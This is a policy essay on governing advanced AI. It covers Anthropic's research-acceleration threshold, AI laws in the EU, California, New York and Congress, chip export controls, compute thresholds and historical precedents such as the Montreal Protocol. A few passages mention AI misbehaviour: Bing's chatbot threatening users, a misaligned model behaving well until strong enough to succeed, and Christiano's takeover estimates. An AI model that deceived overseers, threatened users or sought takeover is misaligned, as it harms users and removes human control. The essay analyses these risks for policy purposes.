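Even a firm safety promise is of little use if nobody can tell when it applies. Before its August report, Anthropic revised its threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. Its best tests for this ability had stopped being informative because the models passed nearly all of them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. After METR's November study, its researcher Ajeya Cotra wrote that Anthropic seemed to have passed the point of "dramatic acceleration" in its policy (quoted in Mowshowitz, *AI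 R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A few days later, Anthropic released a stronger model and decided that it did not cross the threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz finds that decision impossible to reconcile with METR's estimate.

This doesn't prove bad faith, since accelerations of 1.3 times and 3 times are both consistent with the evidence. But the company has to resolve the uncertainty itself, and it profits from deciding in favour of release. Officials who set catch limits face the same pressure from fishing fleets, but they don't profit from the catch themselves.

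Protections can also fail after a company puts them in place. Anthropic disclosed in August that a gap in a filter against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons had gone unnoticed for eleven months.

### What the law requires

Some governments have turned parts of these promises into law, and members of the US Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the newsletter Transformer, compares the three main federal proposals, each of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department.

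| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Main requirements | Could the government block a model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Rules for general-purpose models began in August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 | Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce severe risks, guard against theft and report serious incidents | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents, usually within 15 days, and not punish whistleblowers | No |
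| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Similar to California's, with incident reports within 72 hours | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill in Congress | Federal evaluations, but no binding safety standards | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Bill in Congress | Government approval before the release of an advanced model | Yes |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for unintended harm to outsiders; possible limits on how fast abilities grow | Yes |

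A January 2026 guide by METR for the staff of AI companies also covers an Illinois measure, SB 315.

California's law makes it harder for a company to abandon its framework quietly, but the company still writes it. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. The main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of such a company's yearly revenue. The European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide revenue, a far stronger deterrent.

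The EU has also shown that early rules can be delayed. Its requirements for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to begin in August 2026. Lawmakers postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as lifts and toys. The postponement does not affect the duties on the most powerful models, and those duties matter more for catastrophic risk.

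Unlike the state laws, the American bills would give the government power to stop a model. None of the bills would override stronger state laws. But most measures in the SAFE AI Act would start only 18 months after it passed. Time horizons growing at METR's rate would double five times in that period, from 27 hours to more than 860. Even at half that rate, they would grow more than fivefold. Congress could shorten the delay by letting the regulator hire staff and write tests before its powers begin.

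Chesterman argues that major changes in global institutions usually need a crisis, with the ozone treaty as a rare exception. He notes that Britain and the United States renamed their AI safety institutes within two years of the first AI safety summit, and that many who attended the 2025 summit thought it resembled a trade show. All three American proposals came after the break-ins, which fits his view. Their timing also suggests that accidents short of a catastrophe can sometimes create part of the pressure for change that a crisis would.

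### Chips as a chokepoint

Governments can control chips more easily than software. Chips are AI's best candidate for a chokepoint, meaning a scarce material, machine or supplier that a dangerous activity can't do without. Developers train the strongest models on tens of thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC makes them in Taiwan, and TSMC relies on printing machines that only one company, ASML of the Netherlands, can build. A few governments can therefore decide who gets enough chips to train a large model.

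The United States has restricted sales of its best chips to China since 2022, but Chinese developers could still rent them from data centres in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to close this gap. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a licence if they go into data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. This control needs no inspectors inside China, and it could cause substantial delays. The Business Times reports that the Chinese developer Moonshot expects to wait a year or more between major releases, twice as long as before, if it loses all access to rented chips abroad.

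But the rule serves the rivalry with China more than it serves safety. It slows Chinese developers however careful they are, and it adds no requirements for American ones. To use chips as a safeguard, governments would have to attach safety conditions to them, such as an independent test before a very large training run, and hold their own companies to the same conditions. If export controls push China to make its own chips, as Ord warned, the chokepoint will eventually disappear.

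Openly released models weaken chip controls further. A developer can publish a model's weights, the file of numbers that determines how it behaves. Anyone can then run or alter the model with far fewer chips than it took to train, and the developer can't recall the weights. The best open models are Chinese and only months behind the leading American ones. Chip controls can widen that gap, but they can't protect anyone from a dangerous model once someone has published it.

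Better training methods also reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability, halving it about every eight months according to a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the size at which California's law begins to apply. At that rate, after four years, or six halvings, a developer could reproduce the ability with about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That is below both California's threshold and the 10²⁵ operations at which the EU presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk".

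The largest models keep growing. According to *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025), the computing used to train AI rose four- or fivefold each year between 2010 and 2024. A fixed computing threshold therefore catches the first developers to reach a new ability but misses those who copy it later with less computing. The threshold gives governments a few years to study the danger and prepare for wider access, and they would waste that time if they treated it as a permanent barrier.

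### Should governments wait for better evidence?

Many people who oppose strict rules on AI say that governments should wait for evidence of harm. Governor Gavin Newsom made this argument in 2024, when he vetoed an earlier and stricter Californian bill. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) reply that the available evidence tends to understate the risks. Developers decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never publicly explained why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Researchers study what is easy to measure, and most academic computer scientists have at some point worked for large technology companies or taken their money. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before it exploded on its tenth launch.

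Casper and colleagues separate rules about what developers may do from rules about how they do it. In food law, banning an ingredient is an example of the first kind, and requiring a nutrition label is an example of the second. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone a ban, but argue that it is a reason to require labels sooner, because labels produce the missing information. They list 15 measures of the second kind, including registration of large models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, in February 2025 the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States had fully adopted one, a government institute for AI safety.

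They also explain that the documents have to be compulsory because lawyers advise companies not to write down the dangers of their products, in case an opposing lawyer reads the memo in court. If every developer must keep such records, and courts can compare one company's precautions with another's, a careless company has more to lose.

Reporting requirements are a good answer to Collingridge's dilemma because they are an early safeguard that also produces information. Casper and colleagues see little downside beyond some unnecessary paperwork. That may be too optimistic, since the paperwork would be a heavier burden for small developers if a threshold later covered them. Casper and colleagues concede that the information might lead to stricter rules, but argue that this is no reason for a democracy to avoid collecting it. The larger limitation is that reports do not stop anything by themselves.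 The public also still cannot see most of the evidence that persuaded METR, which had unusual access to Anthropic.

Casper and colleagues compare the AI industry with tobacco and oil companies, which spent decades casting doubt on evidence of harm. The comparison now fits some AI companies less well. OpenAI wants the law to require developers to report how far AI is speeding up their research. Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). But METR found that his company, Anthropic, was speeding up at the time, and a draft federal bill that leaked from the company would have overridden much state law.

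Kolt and colleagues think acting early can be better than waiting for more information. They compare AI to an epidemic, in which closing a border does the most good at the start, when officials know least. In their example, a flaw in a widely used automated trading tool could spread losses through a market before regulators understood it. The comparison is less persuasive for harms that build up slowly, such as job losses, because officials can still act after they see them. Kolt and colleagues also find that most AI rules allow for revision without specifying what information should prompt it. Regulators who wait should at least decide in advance what evidence would lead them to act.

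Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, three of the researchers whose caution Casper and colleagues had criticised, set out a position between alarm and complacency in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep growing quickly, but they think people and organisations change slowly and will set the pace of its effects. They would reform institutions and put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. Resilience doesn't depend on chips, thresholds or a developer's good faith, and it would still help after somebody published a dangerous model.

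The gap that METR found between checkable tasks and those that need judgement supports Kapoor and his co-authors. Their view is harder to apply inside the AI companies, which can use new models for AI research before hospitals, courts or schools have adapted. They take that possibility seriously but do not assume that it ends in superintelligence. The break-ins also happened before the rest of society had adapted.

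Some of the people closest to the strongest models are much more worried. *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many staff at both companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October and said the companies were not nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* says Robinson's worries are mostly about ordinary harms, not extinction. Employees can see evidence that outsiders cannot, but those who speak to reporters or resign may not be typical.

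Keeping a model inside the company is only a partial safeguard. It prevents misuse by customers, but a misaligned model could still do damage from within, and the company can still use it to build a stronger one. A law that applies only on release, like the approval rule in the MONITOR Act, would not cover this internal use. Bostrom suggests pausing between building a system and releasing it widely, but the pause would help less if the company kept using the system for research in the meantime.

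Christiano takes the most urgent view, putting the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if developers build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He thinks a takeover attempt against a government could succeed as early as 2027. He wants companies to slow down now, until they and governments have the security and institutions to stop later if they must. His timeline is one expert's judgement, and slow progress on open-ended tasks is a reason to doubt it. But his first steps include transparency and shared safety standards, which overlap with the 15 measures that Casper and colleagues proposed. A government can begin on those without accepting his estimate of the risk.

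## Do the chances to act close as capabilities grow?

Christiano wants AI companies to slow down now because he expects slowing down to be much harder later. Most people who argue for early safeguards also expect them to become harder to adopt for at least one technology, but their reasons differ and don't all apply to the same dangers. A safeguard may still be possible after its window closes.

### Cheaper access, more sites and permanent releases

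The simplest reason these chances close is that technologies get cheaper. While a technology is expensive, only a few governments or companies have it, and a safeguard needs only their agreement. As the price falls, more people can use it, including some who would never agree to a safeguard. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, is the fullest recent account of how such chances close, and it gives figures for AI. In late 2022, processing a million tokens, or fragments of words, with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 cost $20. By March 2025, a faster and better model did the same for about four cents, a 500th of the price. But this is the cost of using a model, and training the largest ones still takes so many chips that few companies can do it.

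Inspectors also have more to cover as sites multiply. An agency that can make 100 visits a year can see each of 50 plants twice. If there are 5,000 plants, each has a 2% chance of a visit in a given year, and the agency would need 10,000 visits to see each one twice. The problem is worst when the sites are small and look ordinary.

Some releases are permanent, and how much a late response can achieve depends on what happens to the thing released. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the best-known chemicals that damage the ozone layer, break down over decades once factories stop making them. A published AI model remains available for as long as anyone keeps a copy, and a contagious virus multiplies. A late ban on production therefore still does a lot of good against CFCs, less against an AI model, and almost none against a virus that is already spreading.

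### Technological momentum

Entrenchment usually takes longer. The historian Thomas Hughes called its effect technological momentum. Hirsh and Sovacool explain in *Technological Systems and Momentum Change* that he meant a large system gathers machines, organisations and attitudes that keep it growing in the same direction.

American electricity supply is an example. From the early twentieth century, managers such as Samuel Insull of Chicago bought ever larger steam turbines, which made each unit of electricity cheaper. Cheaper electricity attracted more customers, and their demand justified still larger turbines. Between 1892 and 1970, the household price fell from 544 cents per kilowatt-hour to 10 cents, in 2004 money. The industry gained supporters, including the banks that financed it, the manufacturers that equipped it and the universities that trained its engineers. As early as 1898,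 Insull argued for state regulation because it would make borrowing cheaper and protect his company from takeover by the city. The regulators who followed had small budgets and little wish to challenge an industry whose prices kept falling. By the 1920s, anyone who wanted a different kind of electricity system would have had to overcome all these groups.

The system lost much of its momentum in the 1960s and 1970s. The largest turbines had stopped becoming more efficient and broke down too often. The energy crisis of 1973 raised fuel prices, and customers who had been content turned against the industry. Then an obscure part of a 1978 law encouraged small independent plants, which proved able to compete with the big ones. Hughes thought this kind of change took "a confluence of contingency, catastrophe and conversion". In *Reconfiguration, Contestation, and Decline*, Sovacool, Lovell and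 Ting therefore add later phases to his account of how large systems develop. Momentum does not last forever, but in this case it lasted about half a century and ended without anyone planning it.

Hughes also found evidence that early rules can be powerful. British laws from 1882 onwards kept electricity supply within the boundaries of local governments, some of which were medieval. Early in the twentieth century, greater London had 65 electrical utilities and supplied current at 10 different frequencies, while Chicago had a single system (Hughes, 1991, *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*). Parliament had shaped a young technology, as the dilemma of control would suggest, but as a result Londoners paid more for electricity and used less of it.

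### Precedents, delays and not knowing who will win

MacAskill and Moorhouse are mainly concerned with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI takes over most research and a century of technological progress happens in less than ten years. To illustrate this, they imagine the last hundred years at ten times the speed. The first atomic bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum over Cuba. People would not think any faster, and elections and treaty talks would take nearly as long as they do now.

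They therefore look for chances that will disappear before advanced AI can help. Some of these are chances to set precedents. The last important agreement on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years, and they expected new agreements by about 2027. So a rule that governments adopt now could still apply when companies can mine asteroids. Diplomats in Geneva have two years to write rules on autonomous weapons, and those could last as long, if governments agree on any.

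Other chances disappear because of delays. A treaty takes years to negotiate, an official takes years to train, and the people in office when the explosion begins will probably still be in office when it ends. AI researchers can influence companies today by refusing to work for careless ones, but they will lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

The most original part of the account is about agreements that are possible only while nobody knows who will win, behind what philosophers call a veil of ignorance. Suppose that two countries are racing to build superintelligence and the winner will control everything. They could agree beforehand that the winner will keep 80% and give the loser 20%. Most people would rather have a certain fifth of a fortune than a one-in-five chance of all of it, because the first part of a fortune is worth more to them than the last. One way to express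 this is to let the value of a share be its square root, so that 80% is worth 0.89 and 20% is worth 0.45. A country with probability p of winning then gains from the agreement if:

0.89p + 0.45(1 − p) > p

| Chance of winning | Value without the agreement | Value with the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| 81% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.85 |

In this invented case, both countries want the agreement while the race is close. Once one of them is more than about 81% sure of winning, it does better by refusing. The American government was in roughly this position in 1946, when it was far ahead and expected to stay there. This kind of window can reopen if the other side catches up, as the Soviet Union had by the first strategic arms talks in 1969.

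An agreement of this kind also has to hold after one side has won, when the winner no longer has any reason to keep its promise. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that it would be very hard to make the promise credible, although they hope that AI could help. They also suggest that AI could make other agreements possible. For example, rivals could send AI delegates that exchange secrets, settle on terms and then forget everything except the result. Coe and Vaynman identified the problem that inspections can show an enemy where to attack. An AI inspector that reported only whether a site broke the rules would ease this problem, but both governments would first have to trust the software, which may be no easier than trusting human inspectors.

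MacAskill and Moorhouse think some work can wait. Searching for new drugs by hand today, for example, will achieve little that AI could not soon do much faster. For the same reason, they would leave most work on nanotechnology, and on technology for changing what people want, until later. This is reasonable, but it depends on AI being able to help before the danger arrives. If terrorists could build dangerous nanotechnology before governments had AI advisers they trusted, starting early would have been worth more than MacAskill and Moorhouse suppose.

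### How a shared rule fails as more people have to keep it

The arithmetic behind Sandberg's unilateralist curse also applies to keeping rules. Suppose that each laboratory able to do a dangerous experiment keeps a rule against it with probability 0.99, and that each decides independently. The chance that all n of them keep the rule is 0.99ⁿ:

| Number of laboratories | Chance that all keep the rule |
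|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 |

The chance that at least one laboratory breaks the rule grows with time, just as it grows with the number of laboratories. If each laboratory has a 0.99 chance of keeping the rule for one year, the chance that ten laboratories all keep it for ten years is only 0.37. Even a small group that nobody joins is therefore not safe indefinitely.

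Real laboratories' decisions are correlated, because they read the same journals and face the same laws and prosecutors. In the extreme case, a hundred laboratories always act together, with a 1% chance that they all break the rule. The chance that all of them keep it is then 0.99, compared with 0.37 if each independently had a 1% chance of breaking it, but any failure involves a hundred breaches at once. The average number of breaches is one in either case. Acting together is much safer for a danger like an engineered virus, where one breach may be enough to cause the harm. It makes little difference on average for pollution, where the harm from each breach adds up.

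AI systems may be especially likely to fail together. Kolt and colleagues point out that many products depend on the same underlying models, so a defect in one model can spread to every product built on it, and an attack that works on one system may work on others with a similar design. One breach can also lead to others, as when a country leaves a treaty because its neighbour has left.

A chokepoint can offset most of the risk that comes from having many actors. Suppose that the 1,000 laboratories all need a material from suppliers who catch 99% of the buyers intending to break the rule. Each laboratory's chance of a breach falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The chance of no breach rises to 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 0.90, the same as for ten laboratories without screening. This works only if buyers can't keep trying. Someone who makes ten independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, has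 about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once. The chokepoint also has to last, and the one in advanced chips won't if China builds its own supply chain.

### Three controls that came late

Growth does not always close the window for action, since CFCs were brought under control after they were already in wide use. When 24 countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, factories were making more than 1.8 million tonnes a year of the chemicals it covers, according to the United Nations Environment Programme's *Achievements in Stratospheric Ozone*. Refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam all depended on them. The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that DuPont, the largest producer, told Congress that year that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis.

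The treaty's original terms were too weak. According to *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?*, by the US ocean and atmosphere agency NOAA, ozone-destroying chemicals would have kept building up under those terms, and even under the stricter ones of 1990. Only the changes of 1992, which brought forward the end of CFC production in rich countries to 1996, put the atmosphere on course to recover. The members could move this fast partly because of an unusual clause. When they agree to speed up cuts in a chemical the treaty already covers, the change applies automatically to every country that has ratified it, according to the US environmental regulator, the EPA. Poorer countries had more time and received financial help. They halved their use of CFCs by 2005 and had cut it by 85% in 2007, according to the Multilateral Fund, which pays for this work.

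Emissions fell by almost 80% between 1987 and 2022. In NOAA's scenario without a treaty, they grow by 3% a year, so by 2022 they would have been 2.8 times their 1987 level (1.03³⁵), or roughly 14 times what they actually were.

Several things made this easier than it looks. A few chemical companies made most of the CFCs, and they could expect to sell the substitutes. DuPont's chairman told senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts, but within weeks, in March 1988, the company announced that it would stop production. Scientists could also check compliance by sampling the air, which contains everybody's emissions, instead of visiting every factory. In 2018 they noticed that somebody was secretly making CFC-11, a banned gas. The cheating only slightly delayed the ozone layer's recovery, because the treaty could work without perfect compliance.

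But acting late still had lasting consequences. The WMO (2026), the UN's weather agency, reports that the 2025 ozone hole over Antarctica was one of the weakest since 1992. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that the next one was the largest in a decade, mainly because of unusual winds. Scientists still expect the hole to recover, but not until the 2060s or 2070s, some eighty years after the treaty.

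The Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, 82 years after the first large gas attack at Ypres. The United States destroyed the last of its stock in July 2023, after more than 30 years of work, according to VOA. By then the OPCW (2023), which carries out the convention, had verified the destruction of all 72,304 tonnes that its members had declared. Some governments may have kept secret reserves, according to Inquirer's *US destroys its last chemical weapons, watchdog hails milestone*, and four countries had not joined the convention. The OPCW also warned of recent attacks and new toxic chemicals. The inspectors' work has no natural end, because the knowledge of how to make chemical weapons remains after the weapons are destroyed.

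Leaded petrol took longest to control. By the 1970s almost all petrol contained lead, and in 2002, when the UN began its campaign, 117 countries still used it. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that the last service stations to sell it, in Algeria, stopped in July 2021. The campaigners had to overcome resistance from fuel dealers and lead producers, and helped refineries invest in new equipment. In rich countries, the additive's defenders had already lost the support of the powerful car industry, which had once promoted lead but now wanted it removed because its new catalytic converters needed unleaded petrol.

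UNEP cites an estimate that the ban on leaded petrol prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. The toll must have been lower when there were fewer cars, but even if it averaged a tenth of that figure, more than 11 million people died early in the 97 years between the first public alarm, in 1924, and the last sale. The window for a ban never closed completely, but missing the early chance may have been one of the most harmful mistakes in the history of technology.

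These three successes are not a fair sample. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, and yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Coal and oil are far more entrenched than CFCs ever were, and for a long time they had no cheap substitutes. For catastrophic risks, it also matters that the harm in all three successes came from many separate acts over many years, so even a late rule with some cheating could prevent most of the harm that remained.

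### How crises open political windows

The political scientist John Kingdon used the word "window" in a different sense. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), based largely on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington, he asked why governments suddenly take up some ideas and ignore others. He described three more or less separate "streams": problems that people notice, proposals that specialists have been refining for years, and political events such as elections and changes in the public mood. A policy window opens when a disaster or a new government allows somebody to bring the three together. It usually closes soon afterwards, because officials believe they have dealt with the problem, attention moves elsewhere, or nobody had a workable proposal ready.

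Kingdon's windows depend on attention and political will, so they can open again however advanced a technology has become. The deep cuts in nuclear weapons after 1985 followed a change of leadership in Moscow. In March 1985, governments signed a framework agreement on ozone that committed them to little more than research and further talks. Two months later, British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. The diplomats already had a forum and a draft to work on, and they finished the Montreal Protocol in a little over two years. The early work did not itself restrict anything, but it was valuable because it prepared people to use a crisis.

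A crisis can restore political will, but it does not reduce the number of laboratories or delete a published file. Some catastrophes also leave no chance to try again. Bostrom made this point about existential risks in general. Eliezer Yudkowsky applies it to AI, arguing that developers must get it right the first time they build a system powerful enough to kill everyone, because nobody would be left to correct a mistake.

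A partial answer is that smaller disasters often come first. Under the power law in the terrorism example, there is only a 10% chance that the first disaster to kill at least 1,000 people will kill 10,000 or more, so governments would probably get a warning they could survive. But this assumes that large disasters are bigger versions of small ones. A mirror bacterium might cause no harm until somebody made one that could spread. A misaligned AI system might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, and its good record would make people less careful. Waiting for Kingdon's window is a bad plan for dangers of this kind, and the best hope of political will may be an accident with a related technology, like the AI break-ins of 2026.

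### When a window closes for good

The window for safeguards closes for good when a single breach can cause the harm, what it releases lasts or multiplies on its own, and nobody has a defence. Creating a hardy mirror bacterium could meet all three conditions. Publishing a dangerous AI model meets the second, but people may still be able to limit the damage by fixing the weaknesses it could exploit.

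The window for early safeguards partly closes when people can stop adding to a danger but can't remove what is already there. This happened with CFCs, and it happens with knowledge of chemical weapons. A safeguard adopted at that point is still worth having, but it does less than an earlier one would have, and somebody has to maintain it for decades.

A window can reopen when the danger depends on continued production or on a political quarrel. Someone may invent a substitute, an industry's interests may change, rivals may become more equal, or a new leader may accept inspections that the last one refused. The timing of these changes is unpredictable, and people have to survive the danger until one happens.

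For the same technology, some chances to act can be closed while others are open or have yet to open. With AI, governments can't take back published models, but they can still control the training of much stronger ones as long as that requires scarce chips. An agreement between the United States and China to share the benefits may become possible if the race tightens.
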